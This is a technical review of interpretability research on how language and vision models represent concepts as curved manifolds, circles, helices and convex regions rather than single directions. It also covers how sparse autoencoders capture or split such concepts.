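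Crabbé and van der Schaar report that these regions locate concepts more accurately than linear classifiers do, and that the scores agree better with human annotations. But a more flexible classifier will often be more accurate, and its accuracy doesn't show that the network can use the concept. In the example with four animals, the network can't use stripes because only a linear layer follows, and no weighted sum of the two coordinates can detect them. The new score also measures only overlap, whereas TCAV measures how the class score responds to a change in the activation.

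### Adding manifolds together

Clustering has a more basic problem when an activation contains several concepts at once. Suppose a network represents "a Tuesday in March" as the sum of a point on a weekday circle of radius 1 and a point on a month circle of radius 3, in perpendicular planes. There are 84 such sums. Moving to the next weekday changes the activation by 0.87, and moving to the next month changes it by 1.55. An algorithm that links all points closer than a threshold returns twelve groups, one for each month, if the threshold is between these two distances. It returns a single group if the threshold is above 1.55 and leaves 84 separate points if it is below 0.87. No threshold gives a group for Tuesday, because a Tuesday in March is closer to a Wednesday in March than to a Tuesday in April.

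Bhalla and colleagues describe such cases with a model they call the additive mixture of manifolds:

*h* = Σ_(*i* ∈ *S*) *m_i*, with each *m_i* on the manifold *M_i*

*S* is the set of concepts present, which is small compared with the number of concepts the network knows. In the example, *S* contains the weekday and the month, and each contributes one point on its circle. If every manifold is a ray, each *m_i* is a multiple of a fixed direction, and the formula turns into the linear representation hypothesis. (Strictly speaking, the definition requires bounded manifolds, so it covers rays only up to some maximum strength.)

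Each manifold lies in a flat subspace, possibly shifted from zero. Its points have the form *γ*(*θ*)*V* + *b*, where *θ* is the position on the manifold, the rows of *V* are a basis of the subspace and *b* is the shift. For the weekday circle, *θ* is an angle, *γ*(*θ*) = (cos *θ*, sin *θ*), the rows of *V* are *u* and *v*, and *b* is zero. Superposition occurs when the dimensions of all these subspaces add up to more than the number of neurons. In a layer with 768 neurons, 385 circles would be enough, because each spans two dimensions.

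Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that real networks satisfy the model, and they describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues adopt the same definition, also as a hypothesis. They point out that it divides concept discovery into finding which concepts are present and finding where on each manifold the activation lies. Sparsity helps with finding which concepts are present, but there is no reason for the coordinates within a manifold to be sparse.

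The definition doesn't limit how many dimensions a manifold can span, so even a curve can wind through hundreds. Fel and colleagues expect trained networks to avoid this, because concepts that span many dimensions overlap more and interfere with each other. Their method for recovering the summed manifolds therefore assumes that each one fits into a small subspace.

### How similarity can encode distance

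The additive mixture also does not explain why a manifold has one shape and not another. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes an answer that starts by defining a concept as a metric space, which is a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. Years form an interval, and the distance between two years is their difference. Dates form a circle, on which 31 December is one day from 1 January. A concept that is only present or absent has a single value.

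In their version of the additive model, each concept contributes a strength multiplied by a vector of length one, and the vector encodes the value. They then make two assumptions. The first is a continuous one-to-one correspondence between values and vectors. It implies that an interval becomes a curve and a circle becomes a loop, but it allows any amount of stretching and bending. The second is that for values *z* and *z*′ that are close together, the cosine similarity of their vectors depends only on the distance *d* between them and falls as *d* grows:

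cosine similarity = *g*(*d*²), with *g*′(0) < 0

The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For close values this is approximately −2*g*′(0)*d*², so a small step of length *d* in the concept becomes a step of length √(−2*g*′(0)) *d* in activation space. Adding up the steps along a path gives the paper's main theorem:

length along the manifold = √(−2*g*′(0)) × length in the concept

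If time runs continuously around the weekday circle, two moments *d* days apart have a cosine similarity of cos(2π*d*/7), and the factor that converts days to distance along the circle is 2π/7, or 0.90. Monday and Thursday are three days apart, which is 2.69 along the circle but only 1.95 in a straight line. Cosine similarity between nearby points therefore determines distances along the whole manifold, even though cosine similarity between distant points doesn't match those distances.

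The theorem applies only to continuous concepts. If the weekdays are seven isolated values, there are no small steps between them. Both assumptions then hold wherever the network puts the days, as long as no two share a vector.

The account may also explain why manifolds bend through more dimensions than they seem to need. Later layers take weighted sums of an activation's components. If a network represented temperature on a straight line, from *z* = 0 for cold to *z* = 1 for hot, no weighted sum could be highest for lukewarm. If the activation also contains *z*², the sum *z* − *z*² is highest at *z* = 0.5, which is lukewarm. More bends allow later layers to compute more functions of the concept directly. Modell and colleagues found that the weekdays and months in the language model Mistral 7B, which look circular in two dimensions, also curve through a third.

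To test the theory, they used representations of colour names and dates from an OpenAI text-embedding model. They also used a sparse autoencoder to isolate representations of the years of the twentieth century in the small language model GPT-2. They linked each point to its nearest neighbours, measured the shortest paths through these links and compared the path lengths with distances in the concept, such as the gap between two years. The years came out almost perfectly in order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But the path lengths were not proportional to the number of years, because recent years were farther apart in the representation.

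Modell and colleagues then replaced the year with log(2019 − year), because GPT-2 came out in 2019. On this scale, 1990 and 1999 are 4.7 times as far apart as 1900 and 1909. The correlation between these distances and path length reached 0.99. For dates, the correlation reached 0.97 using the ordinary distance around the year. The results for colours, arranged by hue, supported the theory only weakly.

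The result for years is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the obvious one had failed. Any curve fits its concept perfectly if distance is defined as length along the curve. The fit is still some evidence because the formula is so simple, but it would be more convincing if the same formula also predicted the spacing in another model, using that model's release date.

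The measurements have other weaknesses. In the two text-embedding examples, the distances matched only after projection onto a few principal components, although the discarded components often had clear structure. A single wrong link between neighbours can create a shortcut that badly distorts the path lengths, and Modell and colleagues say researchers often have to remove such links by hand. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) later found that, for cyclic concepts such as weekdays and months, distances along the manifold correlate strongly with distances in the model's behaviour.

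### Adding convex regions

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, proposed that activations are sums of points from convex regions. They named this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all points you can get by adding one point from each of several sets.

The hypothesis divides a large set of archetypes into groups called tiles. A tile that is present contributes a convex mixture of its archetypes:

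*h* = Σ_(*i* ∈ *S*) (*z_i*₁*a_i*₁ + *z_i*₂*a_i*₂ + …)

A token that covers part of a rabbit might combine a point near the rabbit corner of an animal tile with points from a position tile and a depth tile. Single archetypal analysis is the case with only one tile. Under this hypothesis, a concept is an archetype or the region around it, and an activation expresses the concept by being close to it rather than by extending far along a direction.

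Convexity is a strong requirement for some concepts. When the seven weekdays lie on a circle, the smallest convex region containing them is a heptagon, which includes the circle's empty centre. The additive mixture of manifolds leaves the centre out. The convex version better suits concepts whose intermediate points are meaningful, such as depth or colour. Peter Gärdenfors had earlier described human concepts as convex regions in a space of qualities.

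Fel and colleagues also argue that transformers produce this geometry naturally. For each token, an attention head computes a convex mixture of value vectors, so the result lies in their convex hull. A linear step then transforms the hull but leaves it convex. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of the transformed hulls.

This argument is correct for a single image, but the hypothesis needs archetypes that all images share. The network computes the value vectors from each image, so the corners of the hulls change from one image to the next. The argument also doesn't explain why only a few tiles would be present, since every head contributes to every token. And it covers only attention, while a transformer layer also contains a feed-forward network with a non-linear step.

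### The evidence from DINOv2

Fel and colleagues developed the hypothesis while studying the image model DINOv2. They began with an archetypal SAE with 32,000 atoms, 8 of them active per token. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the stability of this type of SAE to initialisation and the choice of metric. The SAE's atoms were more closely aligned than random vectors, and some formed opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts. Within one image, the tokens formed a smooth, low-dimensional set that remained smooth after the researchers removed position information. These findings don't fit well with the view that concepts are sparse, nearly perpendicular directions.

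Fel and colleagues then compared straight lines between tokens with paths through a graph of nearest neighbours. The straight lines soon left the region where real tokens lie, while the graph paths stayed close to it. Fel and colleagues take this as evidence for the hypothesis, but a Minkowski sum of convex regions is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The straight-line result therefore fits the hypothesis only if different tokens use different tiles, which it allows, or if the tokens leave much of the region empty. The graph paths run from one real token to the next, so they were almost certain to stay close to real tokens.

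Another test applied archetypal analysis to the tokens of single images. About ten archetypes per image reconstructed the 768-dimensional tokens with lower error than the SAE. The comparison is uneven, because archetypal analysis fitted new archetypes to each image's 261 tokens, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. Mixtures of ten archetypes also lie in a flat set of nine dimensions, so PCA with nine components would fit at least as well. The low error therefore shows mainly that the tokens of one image vary in few ways. A comparison with PCA would be a more direct test, because it would show how much accuracy the convex mixtures lose.

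Finally, the archetypes tended to be active in groups, as expected if they belonged to tiles. The SAE's features did not form such groups in the same model, so the pattern may depend on the method. Fel and colleagues call all this evidence preliminary and say that other mechanisms could produce the same results. DINOv2 may also be an unusually favourable case, since its training compares images using two sets of 128,000 prototypes, which encourages it to represent tokens as mixtures of landmarks.

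Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer may not reveal the tiles. For example, take one tile with archetypes (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their Minkowski sum is a hexagon. Three tiles with two archetypes each produce the same hexagon: (0, 0) and (1, 0); (0, 0) and (0, 1); and (0, 1) and (1, 0). The shape alone therefore doesn't show whether the network has two concepts with three archetypes each or three concepts with two. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general, and suggest resolving it with attention weights and the activations of earlier layers, where the terms of the sum are still separate.

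## Do trained networks hold concepts that no single direction captures?

Any two directions span a plane, so a plane that looks meaningful may still hold two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible only if it doesn't break up into simpler ones. To apply their definition, take every activation in which the feature is present and record its coordinates within the feature's subspace. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes divides the coordinates into two groups, *a* and *b*, that meet either of these conditions:

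- Separable: *a* and *b* are statistically independent, so *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*).
- Mixture: the activations fall into two sets that don't overlap, and *b* is constant in one of them, which therefore has fewer dimensions.

Latitude and longitude are an example of a separable feature. Dog breeds are a mixture if each breed has its own direction, because only one of those directions is active at a time.

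Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between *a* and *b* under any rotation. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero if they are independent, so a high index means that the feature is hard to separate. The mixture index is the largest share of activations *f* that fit into a thin band:

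|*v* · *f* + *c*| < *ε* × root mean square of (*v* · *f* + *c*)

The search covers all vectors *v* and constants *c*, with *ε* = 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

For seven equally common weekdays, evenly spaced on a circle, the separability index is 1.95 bits, because knowing either coordinate narrows the day to at most two possibilities. The mixture index is 2/7, or 29%, because no band contains more than two days. If the days instead had mutually perpendicular directions, six of them would have a value of zero along the seventh day's direction, and the mixture index would be 86%.

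Under a strict reading of the definition, though, seven isolated points count as a mixture, because a line can pass through two of them and miss the other five. A circle of weekdays is fully irreducible only if activations also lie on the arcs between the days.

### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They expected an SAE to spread such a feature over several similar atoms, so they grouped atoms by cosine similarity and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they noticed three groups whose reconstructed activations formed circles, with the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each in the right order. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

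They then scored all 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The months fell to 105th in a second ranking, which used the worse of each group's positions on the two indices. The indices therefore narrow the search considerably, but a person still has to recognise the circles.

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". These are the numbers of correct answers:

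| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task.

For the other two models, the researchers trained a linear probe that maps the first five principal components of the activation at the day's token to the day's place on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. If the model answers as though the prompt had named the other day, the circle contains the information about the day that the model needs to answer. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

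In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the change left the logit of the original answer 2.58 below that of the new answer on average. When Engels and colleagues used the plane from the SAE group instead, the gap was 2.01. The SAE plane worked better in other layers. In layer 6, a probe trained on the SAE plane in layer 8 still produced a gap of 2.32, while the ordinary probe from layer 8 had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that the SAE found a plane the model uses.

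Intervening on the circle also usually worked better than swapping the first five principal components, but the comparison is uneven. The circular intervention averaged out the rest of the activation, while the swap left the rest unchanged, including anything else that identified the original day.

### Numbers on a helix

These interventions show that the models read the day from a circle, but not how they add a number of days to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied ordinary addition of numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They propose that the models represent a number *a* as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with these weights:

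*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period *T*, the numbers would lie on a helix. The period of 10 puts 4, 14 and 24 at the same angle on a circle, so the last digit is represented in a plane. For *T* = 2, the sine is zero for every whole number, and the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so a single direction is enough to represent whether a number is even.

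To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number. They replaced the activation at that number with the helix fit for the right number and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. They repeated this with the first nine principal components of the real activation and with a nine-term polynomial in *a*. The table gives the result at each method's best layer.

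| Task | Whole activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| *a* modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| *x* − *a* = 0, solve for *x* | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix does well on addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data. But the principal components did better on three of the six tasks. The helix must be missing something that those tasks require, as Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge.

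In "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition", Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models add numbers by rotation, like moving the hand of a clock. On a circle where the angles repeat every 10 numbers, the angles for 6 and 8 add up to the angle for 14, which is also the angle for 4. They could not isolate the step in which GPT-J performs this rotation.

### Adding months without the circle of months

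Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition rather than rotation. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. Rotation would give the same answer, because August is at 240 degrees on a circle of twelve months and adding half a turn gives 60 degrees, which is February.

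Their main evidence comes from copying activations between tasks. They trained a method to find the subspace that holds the answer to each kind of question around layer 18, then copied the contents of this subspace from questions about months into ordinary additions. When the copied contents came from "six months after August", the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. If answers with extra hundreds are counted as correct, it gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, and the swap never made a month more likely. Questions whose answer is March produced 3 or 15 depending on the sum, so at this point the model had not wrapped sums above 12 back to the start of the year.

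Feucht and colleagues also looked for a circle of months where the model produces its answer. They couldn't reliably find one before layers 22 to 25, although information about the answer was already present after layer 18.

The sum itself does lie on circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting 28 neurons in layer 18 (about 0.2% of those in its feed-forward network) to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others to zero reduced it only to 86%. Each of the 28 neurons changes the activation along a single direction, by adding a multiple of one fixed vector. Neurons with the same period together produce the correct angle on the circle, so it takes several to give the last digit.

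This result limits the conclusion by Engels and colleagues that the circles of days and months are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circle of months seems to identify the starting month, and the addition takes place on other circles. The model still uses planes for the calculation, but not the ones that a plot of the months would suggest. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, so Mistral 7B may work differently.

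### A ring or seven points

Engels and colleagues also looked for activations between the days. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, the activation for "very early on Monday" was shifted slightly towards Sunday and that for "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the test in *Spokes, not a Ring* with 22 clock times on each day, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

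The same kind of shift appeared, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekdays. Most of it followed a direction almost perpendicular to that plane, so time of day looks like an ordinary one-dimensional feature here.

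Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" to test whether the arcs instead represent uncertainty about the day. Greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days, rather than around the circle towards the other day.

The test Olah suggested, looking for midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, therefore counts against a continuous ring. This weakens the best-known example of an irreducible feature, since seven isolated points meet the strict definition of a mixture. The order of the days is still real, and a list of seven separate directions would leave it out. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are an unfavourable test for continuity because the concept has only seven values. They leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

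### Counting characters

A count of characters has many more values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. Suppose lines hold 50 characters and the current one has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to break the line first. The model receives only tokens, and its input doesn't include their lengths.

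Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for every count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. The concept therefore has an intrinsic dimension of one but spans about six linear dimensions. Ten SAE-like features together cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55.

A linear regression nevertheless predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. A probe can do this if the curve advances steadily along one direction as the count rises, even if it bends in other dimensions. A linear probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a quantity lies on a line, even when the probe predicts a number rather than a yes-or-no label.

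Two interventions connect the curve to the model's behaviour. Removing the character-count subspace made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for another count within the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width in a way that a straight line couldn't. An attention head compares two quantities with a dot product. If the count and the width were each encoded along a straight line, the dot product would grow with both and wouldn't peak where they match. On a curve, the head can rotate one set of points so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which makes the dot product highest just before the line of text is full. Packing 150 counts along a straight line would also either put neighbours too close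 together to tell apart or make some activation vectors extremely long.

The model's final decision needs little more than a single direction, although an earlier stage of the same task needs a strongly curved representation. Near the output, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Both have a small range, up to about 15, and their representations curve only moderately. A flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't, with an AUROC of 0.91 on real text.

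### Codes that use length

In all of these cases, the network represents a change in meaning as a change in the activation's angle. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that use the activation's length instead. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single activation as it goes. Csordás and colleagues trained these networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. The last activation before the network starts its answer must therefore contain the whole sequence.

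In the smallest networks, each symbol has one direction, and its position in the sequence determines the length of its vector. For example, let *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0, 1), and let the lengths for the three positions be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence *a*, *b*, *a* gives the activation (1.01, 0.1). The strongest symbol is *a*, so the network outputs *a* and receives it as its next input. It then subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1), and *b* is now the strongest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

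No single direction encodes the second symbol of the sequence. The first coordinate is 0.00 or 0.01 for sequences starting with *bb*, 0.10 or 0.11 for *ba*, 1.00 or 1.01 for *ab*, and 1.10 or 1.11 for *aa*. As the coordinate rises, the second symbol alternates between *b* and *a*, so no threshold separates the two. A larger subspace doesn't help either, because all positions in the sequence share the same subspace.

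To test this account, Csordás and colleagues tried to swap one symbol for another inside the stored activation and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. They compared three assumptions: a separate subspace for each position, a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring positions, and an onion. These are the success rates for networks with different numbers of neurons:

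| Assumption | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The onion method works even in large networks that have a subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses onions. The failure of both kinds of subspace in the two smallest networks is stronger evidence that those networks do. They have little room for an alternative, since a separate direction for each of 30 symbols in each of nine positions would require 270 directions in 48 or 64 dimensions.

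Onion representations can only store items that the network retrieves in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but suspect that they might learn similar representations because they also store many concepts in limited space.

### Comparing several shapes

The researchers in these studies usually had one shape in mind and looked for evidence of it. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, instead fit several shapes to the same activations. Their method needs a numerical label for each activation, such as the date in the prompt. For each candidate shape, it works as follows:

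1. Calculate how far apart each pair of labels would be on the shape. The first and last days of the year are at opposite ends of a line but next to each other on a circle.
2. Find the linear projection to three dimensions that best reproduces these distances.
3. Apply the projection to activations that played no part in step 2 and calculate the stress, which is lower for a better fit:

*S* = Σ (projected distance − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)²

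Tiblias and colleagues tested seven candidate shapes on prompts about dates, durations, times of day and other temporal expressions, mostly in three small language models. The shapes were a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and clusters at equal distances from each other. Calendar dates fitted a circle, and other expressions fitted lines or clusters. The best shape also changed with the question that followed the date. Adding noise to the subspace of the fitted shape made the models' answers worse, while the same noise in random subspaces made almost no difference.

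Comparing several shapes is a fairer test than looking only for a circle. However, Tiblias and colleagues warn that the scores of different shapes are often close, so they accept the best-scoring shape only if it differs significantly from every other candidate. Close scores are likely if the real shape is a curve through many dimensions. The curve of character counts, for example, can look almost straight in one projection and bent in another. The method also can't find a shape that isn't on the list, and because it needs labels, it can test hypotheses about known concepts but not discover unknown ones.

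### Shapes that come from the data

Prieto and colleagues traced a circle of months in a small network to words that occur in the same texts. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such shapes mathematically for simple word embeddings, which give each word a vector based only on how often it appears near other words. The dot product of two such vectors is approximately

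log(*P_ij* / (*P_i P_j*))

where *P_ij* is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur close together, and *P_i* and *P_j* are their separate probabilities. Suppose that this value depends only on how many months apart two months are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and find that it describes real text well. It implies that the principal components of the month vectors are sines and cosines. The first two draw a circle, and the later ones, with higher frequencies and smaller amplitudes, add ripples to it. The predicted shapes also match those in large language models.

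The circle survived when every sentence that mentioned two months was removed. The proposed explanation is a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects how often many other words occur. Months that are close together therefore occur with similar words, even if they never appear in the same sentence. If circles arise this way, it is not surprising that GPT-2 has them but fails on the calendar questions.

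Sequences with two ends produce arches for a similar reason. Suppose that the vectors for five consecutive years have length one, and that their dot products halve with each year of separation: 0.5, 0.25 and so on. PCA then gives these coordinates:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | −0.62 | −0.48 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Second component | 0.43 | −0.15 | −0.56 | −0.15 | 0.43 |

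The first component puts the years in order, and the second separates the ends from the middle, so a plot of the two looks like a U. The five vectors don't lie on a line, so the bend is not an artifact of PCA. But almost any ordered concept will produce a bend if similarity fades with distance. An arch or loop in a plot is therefore evidence that the concept spans more than one dimension, but only an intervention can show that the network uses the extra dimensions.

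### How common the exceptions are

The strongest cases all involve calendars, numbers or counts, which researchers chose because they have an obvious order. The researchers' prompts also hold almost everything else constant, which makes the chosen concept stand out in PCA. In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same weekday scattered by 0.65 times the radius of the circle that the weekdays form, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They recovered seven clear clusters by substituting each day in turn into the same passage and subtracting the average activation of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii.

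Many concepts need only one dimension. Whether a statement is true, or whether a number is even, has only two values, and one direction can represent both. Llama 3.1 8B's representation of time of day suggests that some concepts with many values are also mostly one-dimensional. The exceptions therefore don't show that directions describe most concepts poorly.

None of these studies drew a representative sample of concepts and counted how many needed more than one dimension. Methods that learn blocks of atoms come closer to such a count because they don't start from a chosen concept. Engels and colleagues came closest, finding three readily interpretable circles in 1,000 groups of SAE atoms from GPT-2. That isn't an estimate of how common such features are, because the search depended on the clustering and scored only two-dimensional projections. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why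 they didn't find more. There may be few such features, most may have more than two dimensions, or some of the other high-scoring groups may have a meaning that nobody has recognised.

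## What does a sparse autoencoder do with a concept that is not a direction?

Engels and colleagues may have found so few circles because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can spread a circle over dissimilar atoms. How it does this depends on how many atoms can be active at once.

Take a concept whose activations form a circle of radius 1, and an SAE with *n* atoms spaced evenly around it. If only one atom can be active, the best reconstruction of an activation is its projection onto the nearest atom. An activation at an angle *δ* from that atom has an error of sin(*δ*). The worst case lies halfway between two atoms, where *δ* = π/*n*:

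worst error = sin(π/*n*)

With only one atom active at a time, the largest error is 0.71 for four atoms and 0.38 for eight, and getting it below 0.1 takes 32 atoms. If two atoms can be active at once, the four atoms (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) rebuild the whole circle exactly. For example, the activation (0.6, −0.8) is 0.6 times the first atom plus 0.8 times the last. Using 32 atoms is therefore useful only because it allows a sparser representation.

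An L1 penalty has a similar effect, although it sets no limit on the number of active atoms. Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the four-atom SAE needs two strengths of 0.71, or 1.41 in total, while an atom pointing straight at the activation needs only 1. For exact reconstruction with *n* evenly spaced atoms, the total strength averages (*n*/π) tan(π/*n*) around the circle:

| Atoms | 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
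|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average total strength | 1.65 | 1.27 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

Extra atoms keep lowering the penalty, but by less and less. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports this for ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As atoms were added, each one covered a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly. The SAE could use dozens of atoms on the circle before the loss levelled off.

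### Two proofs about splitting

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend both calculations to concepts with more dimensions. Suppose a concept occupies a *d*-dimensional subspace, its activations lie at distance *t* from zero, and at most *k* atoms can be active for it. If *k* is smaller than *d*, the number of atoms *N* that keeps every error below *ε* satisfies

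*N* ≥ *C* (*t*/*ε*)^((*d* − *k*)/*k*)

where *C* does not depend on *ε*. For the circle with one active atom, the exponent is 1, so halving the error takes about twice as many atoms. For a concept with six dimensions, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32 if one atom can be active, by 4 if two can, and by 2 if three can. Once six can be active, a basis of the subspace is enough and the concept need not split.

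The proof assumes that the activations fill at least a small patch of the sphere of radius *t* in the subspace. A circle does this in its plane. The curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku does not, because it is one-dimensional but winds through about six dimensions. Atoms placed at regular intervals can cover a curve of fixed length, and halving the error takes only about twice as many atoms. The steep growth therefore applies to concepts that vary in many ways at once, not to every concept with a large linear span.

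The second proof concerns the L1 penalty. It starts from a dictionary with one atom for each dimension of the concept, all perpendicular, and assumes that the encoder finds the best strengths for every activation. Adding an atom in any other direction within the subspace lowers the average loss, provided the penalty is not too large, because the L1 penalty shrinks the strengths. In Dalili and Mahdavi's version of the loss, which halves the squared error, each active strength is too small by *λ*. For an activation in a plane with two positive coordinates, this leaves an error of (*λ*, *λ*). A new atom along (0.71, 0.71) has a dot product of 1.41*λ* with that error, so a small strength *s* on the new atom lowers the error term by about 1.41*λs* and adds only *λs* to the penalty. Spare copies of the original atoms are not stable either, because turning a copy slightly within the subspace also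 lowers the loss.

Neither proof shows that a TopK SAE must split a concept. The first requires a limit below the concept's dimension, and the second applies only to an L1 penalty, as Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge. They also trained TopK SAEs on artificial activations, each the sum of four concepts from a set of 256. They then counted the atoms that supplied 90% of the reconstruction within each concept's subspace:

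| Active atoms allowed | 1 dimension | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

Most of the counts are about twice the number of dimensions, as expected if each axis has one positive and one negative atom. When the count jumped to 647, the share of variance explained within the 16-dimensional subspaces fell from 92.6% to 47.1%, so the SAE had largely failed to represent these concepts. Many of the 647 atoms may belong to other concepts whose directions overlap slightly with the subspace, rather than result from extreme splitting.

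### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Compact capture:** one small group of atoms rebuilds every point on the manifold. The group has no more atoms than the manifold's linear span has dimensions.
- **Shattering:** each atom covers its own region, and different regions have almost no active atoms in common. The circle with 32 atoms, one active at a time, is an example.
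- **Dilution:** several atoms are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of atoms is far larger than the dimension of the span, because many atoms cover the same region.

They also prove that capture is possible under three conditions. Some *d* atoms in the dictionary must span exactly the same *d*-dimensional subspace as the manifold, the reconstruction error must be low, and the dictionary must be incoherent, which means that no two atoms point in similar or opposite directions. Specifically, the absolute cosine similarity of every pair must be below 1/(2*d* − 1). This limit is 1/3 for a circle, so any two atoms must be at least 70 degrees apart, and 1/11 for a curve that spans six dimensions. Under these conditions, an idealised encoder rebuilds the manifold from those *d* atoms with an error of the same order as the SAE's own. Incoherence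 prevents the encoder from confusing an atom in the group with a similar one outside it.

These conditions are hard to meet in practice. The idealised encoder can use negative strengths, so it needs only two atoms for a circle, whereas an SAE needs three. The four-atom solution also violates incoherence, because it contains pairs of opposite atoms. In a published SAE for Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found clusters of atoms linked by cosine similarities of 0.5 or more, which breaks the condition for any manifold that spans two or more dimensions. The theorem also assumes that training has produced the right *d* atoms. It shows that a dictionary of single directions can capture a manifold, but gives little reason to expect that a trained SAE will.

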